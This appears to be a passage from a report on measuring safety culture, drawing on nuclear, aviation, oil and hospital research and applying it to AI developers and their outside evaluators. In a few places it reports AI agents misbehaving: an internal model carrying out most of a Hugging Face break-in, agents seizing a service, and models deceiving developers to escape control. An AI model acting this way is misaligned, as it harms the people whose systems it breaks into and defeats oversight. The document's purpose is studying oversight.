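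The shorter deadline gets help to people sooner but leaves less time to find out what happened. Wei and Heim suggest a brief first report that the developer can amend later.

Neither law creates a general system for reporting near misses. California's definition mostly covers events that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this shows a greatly increased risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The false murder tip would not qualify, and it is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in would. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the European duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, but the model that carried out most of the break-in was an internal prototype.

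Wei and Heim describe a 2023 study by Kesari of American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13% fewer complaints about breaches.

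The deadlines also start only when a developer learns of an incident, so a company that takes three months to notice one can still report it on time. Regulators could require each report to include the dates the incident happened and was discovered, and could publish the typical gap for each developer.

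## Measuring and changing safety culture

The Army pilots in the brigade involved in the Washington collision felt free to raise concerns, yet they had filed no hazard reports for a year. Feeling free to report and actually reporting are both part of safety culture, which is the shared values and habits that determine how much weight safety gets in an organisation's daily work. Safety climate is what employees say in surveys about the priority of safety. Researchers use it as a sign of safety culture because it is much easier to measure, but the brigade's record suggests that employees can give good answers and still have poor habits.

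### From Chernobyl to a list of traits

Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik (2015) recount in *‘Culture’ as a tool and stumbling block for learning* that the sociologist Barry Turner wrote in 1978 about a "collective blindness" to danger among the members of an organisation. A group of nuclear experts who advised the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in their 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident, and it spread quickly without an agreed meaning.

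The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined a safety culture as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that gives nuclear safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. It predicted that everyone in the industry would reply, "But this is what we do already", and so proposed that assessors look for tangible signs, such as enough experienced staff to do safety work without haste, and an internal safety unit that reports to senior managers. It also warned that good practices are not enough if people follow them mechanically. It is harder for an inspector to check whether a reviewer was thinking than whether the review took place.

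American regulators came to the subject through trouble at particular plants. The NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) followed earlier policies prompted by incidents at Peach Bottom, where operators had slept on duty, and at Millstone, where workers suffered retaliation for reporting problems. The NRC revised its inspections after corrosion badly damaged the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse. Its 2011 statement lists nine traits:

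- Leaders show a commitment to safety in what they decide and do.
- Staff identify problems promptly and correct them.
- Everyone takes personal responsibility for safety.
- People plan and control work so that it stays safe.
- The organisation looks for opportunities to learn.
- Staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation.
- Communication keeps its focus on safety.
- People trust and respect one another.
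- Staff have a questioning attitude.

These traits matter most when safety conflicts with production, cost or a schedule. However, the statement is not a regulation, and the NRC does not monitor the traits. Writing down the traits also did not ensure that the NRC itself had them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) cites several surveys in which too many NRC staff feared reprisals.

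### Four ways to assess a culture

**Surveys** reach many people cheaply and allow comparisons between sites, but some people do not reply and others give the answer they think their employer wants. Suppose that 48% of staff respond, about the rate in a survey of American nuclear plants described below, and that 90% of them say they can raise concerns. If only 60% of the others would say so, the true figure for the whole staff is

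(0.48 × 90%) + (0.52 × 60%) ≈ 74%.

**Interviews** can uncover the reasons behind an answer. The psychologist Schein (2014) describes hospitals where rules and persuasion had failed to get enough doctors to wash their hands. When someone sincerely asked groups of doctors why they didn't, they said it was inconvenient and took time. Hospitals then put hand-washing dispensers where doctors needed them. But interviews are slow, the interviewer can influence the answers, and a frightened employee may be even less candid face to face than on a form.

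**Observation** shows what people do when they are being watched, which may differ from what they do otherwise. In a 2014 study at a Canadian hospital, Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues used electronic counters to record how often staff used hand-hygiene dispensers. Staff used them about three times as often when they could see an auditor.

**Document review** covers what people wrote down, such as hazard reports and records of overdue repairs and exceptions to rules. It cannot reveal a problem that nobody recorded. Marshall's system for tracking flight anomalies, for example, left out the O-ring erosion of 1981.

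An assessor can learn most where these methods give different results. Rolfsen (2017), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, found differences between questionnaire and interview results in a 2010 assessment of Norwegian railways, and argues that questionnaires alone are not enough. If everyone says in a survey that they feel free to report hazards, but the files contain no reports, the assessor should ask why.

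### Does a good climate go with fewer accidents?

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) summarises three meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. Safety climate had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with how safely employees said they behaved, and of −0.22 to −0.39 with accidents and injuries. A correlation of 0 means that two measures are unrelated, and 1 or −1 means that one predicts the other perfectly.

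The figures for behaviour are probably too high, because the same people often rated both their employer and themselves. The figures for accidents are more useful but modest. Suppose that climate scores and injury rates both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of −0.24, which is what Jeremy Beus and colleagues found in 2010 across 11 studies of whole organisations. The chance that an organisation with a below-average climate also has an above-average injury rate is then

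0.5 + arcsin(0.24) ÷ π ≈ 0.58, or 58%.

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

A poor climate may lead to injuries, but an injury may also lower the climate score, since people who have just seen a colleague hurt will probably think less of their managers. Studies that measure climate first are therefore better evidence that climate affects injuries. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Sharon Clarke found a correlation of 0.35 in six studies that measured climate before the accidents, and 0.22 in 25 studies that measured it afterwards. But Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted climate better than climate predicted later injuries. The effect probably runs in both directions, and six studies are too few to show which direction is stronger.

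Even a safety climate score taken in advance may predict accidents only indirectly. Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin followed groups of workers for five years and found that a better climate predicted more motivation to work safely, which led to safer behaviour. Safer behaviour predicted fewer accidents the following year, but climate on its own did not.

Most of this research counts injuries to workers, such as falls and cuts. A company can be good at preventing those and bad at preventing explosions. BP had been reassured by declining injury rates before its Texas City refinery exploded in 2005, killing 15 people.

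### The American nuclear plants

Morrow and colleagues looked at how well plants operated as well as how many workers got hurt. In the summer of 2010 they surveyed staff at 63 American nuclear sites, 97% of the total, and received 2,876 usable replies. They compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance that year and the next. The table shows seven of these. A negative number means sites with better scores had fewer problems.

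| Measure of trouble | Same year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Inspection findings about how staff handled problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Human error rate | −0.36 | −0.22 (could be chance) |
| Safety allegations made to the regulator | −0.21 (could be chance) | −0.36 |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (could be chance) | −0.31 |
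| Worker injuries | 0.01 (could be chance) | −0.25 (could be chance) |

Of the 22 correlations with the overall score, 13 were statistically significant by the usual standard. If climate were unrelated to performance, chance would produce about one. This is good evidence that the survey measured something real about how plants run, but weaker evidence that a good climate causes good performance. A badly run plant could have both unhappy staff and frequent shutdowns, and both could continue into the next year. Morrow and colleagues didn't test whether adding the survey results to a plant's earlier record improves forecasts of its performance, which a regulator would need to know.

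In their results, scores for a questioning attitude had some of the strongest correlations with performance, including −0.48 with the next year's allegations. Scores for personal responsibility had few correlations with it, because almost everyone strongly agreed with statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns" (the average was 6.54 out of 7). People are much more willing to criticise their organisation than themselves, so a survey should ask about the organisation.

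### Good scores before bad accidents

In November 2004 the Norwegian company Statoil lost control of a well beneath its Snorre A platform, and gas surrounded the platform but did not catch fire. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) describe how most of the crew left by helicopter while about 35 stayed. Those who stayed broke several safety rules to restore the power, then pumped drilling mud into the well until it was under control.

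Staff had answered a safety culture survey in 2003, and the results were favourable. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared these results with two investigations of the blowout. The investigators described a very different organisation, in which people did not follow procedures, assessed risks poorly and got too little attention from managers. He concluded that the survey had little value for predicting accidents.

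In a similar Dutch case, members of a military helicopter squadron completed a more detailed questionnaire in 2013, choosing among five descriptions of how their unit might behave. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, found that crews had rated themselves well for openness and for balancing safety against the mission. A few weeks after the questionnaire, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor while taxiing. Accident investigators found that the co-pilot had seen the post and had not mentioned it.

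The title of the Dutch paper claims too much. The study covers one squadron, one accident and 31 replies, and the researchers matched the investigators' findings to the questionnaire after they knew what had happened. The answers did contain one warning. On one of the two questions about learning from past incidents, 39% chose the worst description available, more than chose any other. A helicopter had hit a container in a similar accident three years earlier.

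Even if surveys are useful, some accidents will happen at sites with good scores. Suppose that 500 sites with good scores each have a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, and 500 with poor scores each have a 2% chance. We would expect 5 accidents at the sites with good scores and 10 at the others, so a third would happen at sites with good scores. Snorre A doesn't prove that surveys are worthless, but it shows that managers should never relax because of a good score.

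### Can managers change a culture?

Persuading supervisors to talk about safety is among the best-supported ways to change safety culture. In a study published in 2002, the psychologist Dov Zohar had researchers ask maintenance workers about recent conversations with their supervisors, and gave each supervisor weekly feedback on how often safety came up. Senior managers saw the same figures. The supervisors talked about safety more, workers wore earplugs more often, and minor injuries fell. Supervisors in the comparison groups did not change how often they talked about safety. In 2014, Zohar and Tal Polachek published a randomised trial of a shorter version, with only two feedback sessions for each supervisor. Safety climate and safety audit scores improved in the groups with feedback and stayed the same in the others.

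The feedback worked on one specific, countable habit. After a six-year study of more than 30,000 American workers, Miller, Hammond and colleagues also recommend concentrating on managers' behaviour and decisions (*I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture*, 2019). General safety training has a weaker record. In 2012 Lynda Robson and colleagues reviewed 22 randomised trials and found strong evidence that training changes workers' behaviour, but not enough evidence that it reduces injury or illness.

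Hospitals have tried sending executives to the wards to ask staff about safety. Eric Thomas and colleagues randomly assigned 23 units of one hospital to have these visits or not, and reported in 2005 that the visits made no clear difference to units' average safety climate scores. Nurses who had met the executives gave higher scores, but they may have been more enthusiastic to begin with.

A larger trial had a worse result. Anita Tucker and Sara Singer randomly selected hospitals for an 18-month programme in which senior managers watched the work, collected ideas and helped to solve problems. They reported in 2015 that nurses in the 56 participating areas, on average, saw less improvement in performance than nurses elsewhere. Areas did better if they solved many easy problems and made a senior manager responsible for getting each one fixed. A visit raises expectations, and staff who tell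 an executive about a problem and then see nothing happen learn that speaking up is pointless.

In 2013 Sallie Weaver and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of hospital programmes, including executive visits, team training and combinations of several measures. In 29 studies, researchers reported some improvement in culture or patient outcomes. But most of the studies compared the same hospital before and after a programme, so the reviewers rated the evidence as weak. Such gains often disappear when researchers add a comparison group. In 2011 Amirta Benning and colleagues compared nine English hospitals in a national safety programme with nine outside it. Care improved in both groups, and the programme had no detectable extra effect.

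The best hospital results come from programmes that combine work on culture with a precise clinical task. Jill Marsteller and colleagues tested one such programme in a randomised trial in 45 American intensive care units, aiming to prevent bloodstream infections from tubes placed in large veins. Staff learned a short list of steps for inserting the tubes, and their units also worked on improving teamwork and learning from mistakes. By the end of the comparison, these units had 1.33 infections per 1,000 days of tube use, compared with 2.16 in units that had not yet started. The trial cannot separate the effect of the culture programme from that of the insertion steps. A manager who adopts both may not need to know which one helped, but the trial does not show that the culture programme would work alone.

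An organisation's existing culture can also undermine attempts to change it. Rolfsen returned to the Norwegian railways in 2011 and found that managers had worked hard on improvements since the first assessment, but the way they organised this work had much the same shortcomings it was meant to fix. Rolfsen advises managers to understand the assumptions behind everyday work before launching specific measures.

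### Boeing's stated values

Boeing, for example, had an extensive safety culture programme that did not reach its staff. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered a review by outside experts. The experts started work in 2023, interviewed more than 250 people and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents. They published their report in February 2024, seven weeks after a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight.

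The experts found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing had adopted the right vocabulary, including the term "just culture", but many employees could not explain the company's safety programme or its purpose, and some doubted that the reporting system would protect them from retaliation. The procedures were complicated and kept changing. Boeing had also reorganised the management of engineers who check aircraft on the regulator's behalf, to protect them from pressure. The experts thought this helped, but that retaliation was still possible, for instance through decisions about pay.

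Boeing replied that it had taken important steps to foster a safety culture and had more work to do. A review of the company's policies would have missed the failure the panel found, because the policies were roughly right as written. The experts discovered it by asking employees what the policies meant for their work. They made 53 recommendations, and one of the more practical implications is that a company should test a new safety policy as it would a new cockpit display, by checking whether people understand it and can use it.

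### Is culture only a label?

Investigators have blamed many disasters on a poor safety culture. According to the US National Academies, the offshore oil industry alone has used the term to explain accidents from Piper Alpha in 1988 to Deepwater Horizon in 2010. Critics object that "culture" is often just a new name for whatever came before the accident. For example, investigators may infer a poor culture from the fact that people broke rules, then use that culture to explain why they broke them.

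Bye and colleagues found this circular reasoning in Norwegian accident reports. After a worker died between two containers on an offshore installation in 2002, investigators from the oil safety regulator wrote that frequent violations of procedures indicated a poor culture. They also listed culture as one of six causes of the violations, alongside inadequate training and faulty procedures. This reasoning can end an investigation too early, because "poor culture" sounds like a root cause, so investigators may not ask what produced it.

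In 2001, Norway made a sound safety culture a legal requirement without defining it. The regulator hoped that companies would examine their management and working conditions. Many instead started programmes to make individual workers follow the rules, which surprised and disappointed the regulator's officials. The officials later shifted their attention to barriers, the specific defences against an accident, and to whatever weakens them, such as poor design or a heavy workload. Some officials told Bye and colleagues that companies found this easier to act on. Others have defended the vaguer term because it can push companies to look at problems they would otherwise ignore.

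The criticism is right about explanations that rest on the word "culture" alone, because "the company had a poor safety culture" fits any accident. It does not apply to claims about particular practices, which can turn out to be false. Zohar could test the claim that supervisors mentioned safety in fewer than one conversation in ten, and that feedback would raise that figure and reduce injuries. Managers who want to improve a culture would do well to name the specific habit they have in mind where they can, instead of using the word "culture".

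### What outsiders know about AI developers

Most of what the public knows about the culture at AI developers comes from people who have left. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

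David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken". In Digital Market Reports' coverage of his departure, OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

Robinson's view is more informative than most because whoever writes the safety reports has to collect evidence from many teams and sees how they respond. But people who resign are not typical employees, and the word "broken" does not identify which practices failed. The September pause partly supports OpenAI's reply, but it reveals more about how the company reacts to an alarm than about how it normally works.

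Other former employees' silence is not evidence that they were satisfied. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped this condition after journalists reported it. The October 2026 dismissals may also have made current staff more guarded.

Kroll and colleagues believe that the conditions for disaster, including cultures of "no bad news" and permanent rush, are widespread in information technology. They suggest giving safety staff senior positions and rewarding "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for flaws. Many software engineers would recognise these conditions, but Kroll and colleagues don't measure how common they are or compare companies.

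No leading AI developer appears to have published a safety climate survey, and nobody has asked staff at several developers the same questions and published the results. The companies probably run internal surveys, as most large employers do. Wasil and colleagues propose that developers give regulators evidence about their safety culture. At present, a regulator would have to rely on the companies' own descriptions and on complaints from former employees.

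### A survey for AI developers

A useful survey would ask more about recent events than about attitudes, because nearly everyone will agree that safety is important. Where possible, it should ask questions whose answers can be checked against records. The questions below are a starting point.

| Question | What to compare the answers with |
|---|---|
| In the past three months, did you notice a possible safety problem, and did you report it? | The number of reports filed |
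| What happened the last time someone on your team raised a concern: a fix, an explanation, no reply, or trouble for that person? | Dates and outcomes in the reporting system |
| Has your team delayed a training run or release for safety reasons this year? | Records of paused runs and postponed releases |
| When you last discussed a deadline with your manager, did either of you mention safety? | The answers of others on the team |
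| If a colleague stopped a run and turned out to be wrong, what would happen to them? | What happened to people who did so |
| Do you know what you may tell an outside evaluator? | The company's written rules |
| How often did your team use an exception to a safety rule last month? | The list of approved exceptions |
| Did you have enough time to understand the last AI-written code you approved? | The length of the code and of the review |

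An outside organisation should run the survey, with identical wording at each company and in the same two weeks. It should include contractors and people who left during the past year. Reporting only a company-wide average would hide a frightened team among contented ones, so the results should show each large department separately, with no figures for groups small enough to identify anyone. To estimate a percentage for one department to within about 10 points, the organisers need roughly

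1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 96

replies, or fewer if the department is small. They should publish the response rate too, and companies should keep the scores out of managers' bonuses, or managers will lean on staff to give good answers.

To test whether the survey predicts accidents, it would be better to compare teams than companies. With six developers, even a correlation of 0.8 between scores and incidents could be chance. About 85 teams would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and several developers together have far more teams than that. The organisers would record each team's answers first, then count its safety incidents over the following year, adjusting for its incidents the year before. Teams that report honestly will seem to have more incidents, as Edmondson's hospital units did, so the count should rely on automatic monitoring where possible.

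## Judging whether an organisation has become safer

Small failures are common enough to count, so a company can find out within a year or two whether its teams are having fewer of them. Serious accidents are so rare that even a careless organisation may go decades without one, which is why a long clean record usually isn't strong evidence of safety.

### What 24 safe flights showed

NASA had flown the shuttle 24 times without losing one before it launched Challenger. If every flight carried the same risk *p*, the chance of 24 safe flights was (1 − *p*)²⁴. The highest risk still consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

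*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.12, or 12%.

The flight record alone therefore could not rule out losing about one shuttle in every eight or nine flights.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Presidential Commission's report, Feynman found that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. On the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. By the end of the programme it had lost two in 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5, according to *Reflections on safety*. The chance of two or more losses in 135 missions is about 39% on the engineers' figure and less than one in a million on the managers'.

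The first 24 flights could hardly have settled the disagreement, because the chance of no failures was 79% on the engineers' estimate and almost 100% on the managers'. But Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed. Feynman thought that a mature design and very careful inspection might bring a solid rocket's failure rate slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that the shuttle carried people, so "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

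A clean record after a reform does not prove that an organisation has become safer. NASA redesigned the boosters after the Challenger accident and then flew 87 missions without losing a shuttle. Throughout that time, foam continued to fall off the fuel tank, and on the next mission a foam strike led to the loss of Columbia.

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be careful, with a 0.5% chance of a serious accident each year, or careless, with a 1% chance. After ten years without an accident, the probability that it is careful has risen from 50% to only

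0.995¹⁰ ÷ (0.995¹⁰ + 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 0.51, or 51%.

### How large a study would have to be

Researchers could compare many organisations that adopt a safety practice with many that do not. Suppose that serious accidents normally occur once per 100 organisation-years, and that the practice halves the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, each group would need about

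7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) ÷ (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700 organisation-years.

That means following 470 organisations in each group for ten years. With six AI developers, split into two groups of three, the same comparison would take more than 1,500 years.

If events are independent, the number of organisation-years needed in each group to detect a halving is roughly 47 divided by the number of events per organisation per year. For events that happen ten times a year, that is only about five organisation-years. Safety managers therefore have good reason to count smaller, more frequent events, provided these share causes with the accidents they want to prevent.

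### Texas City and the wrong measure

BP counted injuries to workers. On 23 March 2005, staff at its Texas City refinery restarted a processing unit and overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

A panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its American refineries were controlling process hazards, such as fires, explosions and toxic leaks. Handrails and gloves prevent many common injuries, but they don't stop a tower from overflowing, as one did at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board found that most of that tower's startups in the previous five years had involved abnormally high pressures or liquid levels. BP had not investigated those startups as near misses,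 although they were much better evidence of the danger than the injury rate.

Five years later, people again mistook a low injury rate for a sign of safety. On the day the Deepwater Horizon well blew out, executives from BP and the rig's owner were aboard, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day's work. That year, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard that has companies count leaks of hazardous material and the times a safety system had to activate separately from injuries.

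An AI developer could make BP's mistake by tracking how often its chatbot gives harmful answers. That rate matters to customers, but it could fall every month while engineers give agents in training more access to the internet. To measure containment, the developer would have to count escape attempts, unanswered alerts, and jobs running without monitoring.

### Four substitutes for counting accidents

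**Near-miss counts** can rise because staff report more, as Edmondson's study of hospital units suggested. Automatic records, such as the Washington radar data, avoid this problem if the definition of a near miss stays the same.

**Audit findings** depend on how hard the auditors look and what standard they apply. Feynman described how NASA relaxed its standard for the space shuttle's engines. The original rule was to test parts for twice as long as they would have to last. When turbine blades cracked, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, although engineers had already found a crack at that running time. Officials then defended the system by counting only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. An auditor applying the new rule would have found nothing wrong. Auditors should therefore also record every change to a standard and whether they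 keep finding the same fault.

**Time to detect and respond** is harder to manipulate. OpenAI took eight days after its first alert in June 2026 to shut down the service its agents had seized, but less than three hours after an alert in September to stop a run. That suggests improvement, though two incidents of different kinds are weak evidence. The measure also leaves out incidents that nobody has detected, so a company that searches its old records and finds one will appear to have become slower. Planted faults solve this problem because the organisers know how many there are and when each began. To detect a rise from 80% to 90% in the share that staff catch, an organisation would need to plant about 200 faults before the change and 200 after.

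The number of **closed actions** is the easiest measure to manipulate. A team can close 19 of 20 actions by rewriting documents and leave open the one that requires a new valve. At Texas City, managers passed up several chances to replace the vent system with a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely. Reporting the age of the most serious open action is more useful, as is having someone from another team confirm each closure.

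Planted faults and response times seem the best of these measures, because an outsider can check them and staff cannot improve them by reporting less. They still cover only dangers somebody has thought of.

### SUBSAFE

The submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. The US Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a programme intended almost solely to keep water out of its submarines and to let them surface if some gets in. For each critical part, the Navy requires checkable evidence, such as a test result or an inspection record, not just a signature saying the work was done. The manager responsible for cost and schedule can choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and independent staff audit the result.

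In 2003 Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 21 more by now. It has lost one at sea, the Scorpion in 1968, which it had not certified under SUBSAFE. *Reflections on safety* attributes the missing certification to schedule pressure and weak commitment. But investigators never established why the Scorpion sank, so we don't know whether certification would have prevented its loss.

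The difference is too large to be luck, but SUBSAFE may not explain all of it. Submarines had become safer before it began. Between the end of the Second World War and the loss of the Thresher, the Navy lost only two at sea, one after a battery fire and the other after a collision. SUBSAFE was not designed to prevent either kind of accident. Reactors, navigation and training also improved over the same decades. The claim that no certified submarine has been lost depends on what counts as a loss, because the Navy scrapped the Miami after a shipyard worker set fire to it in 2012.

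A collision in 2005 is better evidence of what SUBSAFE achieves. The submarine San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the hull held and the crew brought the submarine to the surface, as SUBSAFE is meant to ensure. SUBSAFE is a strong example of a narrow programme with demanding standards of evidence, although nobody knows how many submarines it has saved.

### Sagan's test of the two theories

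The American nuclear arsenal also has an excellent record, with no accidental nuclear explosion or war. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used its history to test Perrow's theory of normal accidents against the high-reliability school. A clean record can't refute either theory, so he looked for a point on which they disagreed. The high-reliability theory predicted that the archives would show few dangerous failures and an organisation that learned from them, while Perrow's predicted serious near-accidents that nobody had foreseen, some of them caused by safety measures.

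Sagan found many near-accidents. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the warning into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. It had been circling to monitor the early-warning radar there, so that commanders could tell an attack from a technical fault. If it had hit the base and its bombs had exploded, this precaution would have caused what looked like the start of a war. Sagan also found that people in the military often had reasons to play down errors, which limited what the organisation learned.

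Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better than high reliability theory did. Todd La Porte replied that the two theories were more complementary than Sagan allowed. A defender of high reliability theory can also point out that the officer did stop the fighters. Sagan's evidence shows that a perfect safety record can hide near-disasters, but it cannot establish how likely a disaster was, because he searched for dangerous episodes and had no count of the alarms that people handled well.

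### Choosing only the successes

Researchers who study organisations because of their good records can also mistake luck for the effect of good practice. If 100 equally careful organisations each have a 1% chance of a serious accident every year, about 60 of them will have none in 50 years. A researcher who visits those 60 will find respected leaders, regular training and staff who speak up, and may conclude that these habits explain the record, even though the other 40 may have the same habits.

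Organisations that reform after a disaster can look safer even if the reforms did nothing, because some had just been unlucky and would probably have had a better decade anyway. They also tend to change their equipment, managers, budget and rules at the same time, so nobody can tell which change helped. The best remedy is to introduce a practice at some sites before others, choosing the order at random, and to count events that are more common than disasters.

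### Outside assessors at AI developers

Outsiders could collect the same measures at several AI developers if the companies let them see the records. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is not enough, because many risks depend as much on the company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model. For example, they depend on whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour.

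Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get employee-like access. METR had already been working at Anthropic since August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around fifteen interviews over eleven weeks and took no payment.

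An investigation into how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research also showed how the company describes its own risks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

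The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but sounded much more reassuring than the private version, and only someone with access to both could have noticed the difference. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

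The public still cannot check most of METR's work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removal and to explain which findings depended on that evidence. Anthropic's reason is serious for research methods but applies much less to organisational practice, since a competitor could not build a better model from knowing how many days an alert went unanswered.

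Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and METR is not independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but its reports still have some value, because it has published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) also expected Anthropic to revise an earlier risk report after METR's review, though a revised report would not be evidence that anyone at the company works differently.

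### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organisations. The table uses details from Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Task | What it could reveal about how OpenAI works |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against their developers | Whether records of training, monitoring and internal use support OpenAI's claims |
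| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitors planned | How much OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed |
| Transluce | Reviews OpenAI's internal alignment tests for six weeks | Whether the tests are good enough for the decisions that rest on them |
| Goodfire | Analyses the inner workings of models to help monitor and debug training | Little directly, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

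METR's task is probably the most useful for judging the organisation, because it compares what went wrong with what OpenAI noticed. None of the four will study how managers respond when someone raises a doubt, and the terms would make that difficult.

In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, although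 it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

A rule like this is reasonable, since employees can be wrong and rumours can do harm. But the people with the most to say about a company's culture are often the least willing to let the company know they are talking. The October dismissals may have made them more wary. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

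Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Such a model carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, so a public report on a similar problem would have to omit the findings about the model involved. The complete report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could still act on it. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. Over several assessments, that list could become a useful measure of the company's openness.

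### Auditors, laws and ratings

In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that the dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January. The auditors may therefore start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

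In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) warned that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor who certified a model as safe would be giving an opinion. Cotra's objection applies less to claims about how a company works, because an auditor can check whether every training job connects to the halt system, whether graders receive the chain of thought, and how many exceptions to the rules are out of date. SUBSAFE's auditors ask for this kind of practical evidence.

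An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Annual audits could show trends that a six-week pilot cannot, if the auditors ask the same questions each time and publish more than a pass or fail. If they check only whether a company follows its own safety policy, one with a vague policy will pass easily.

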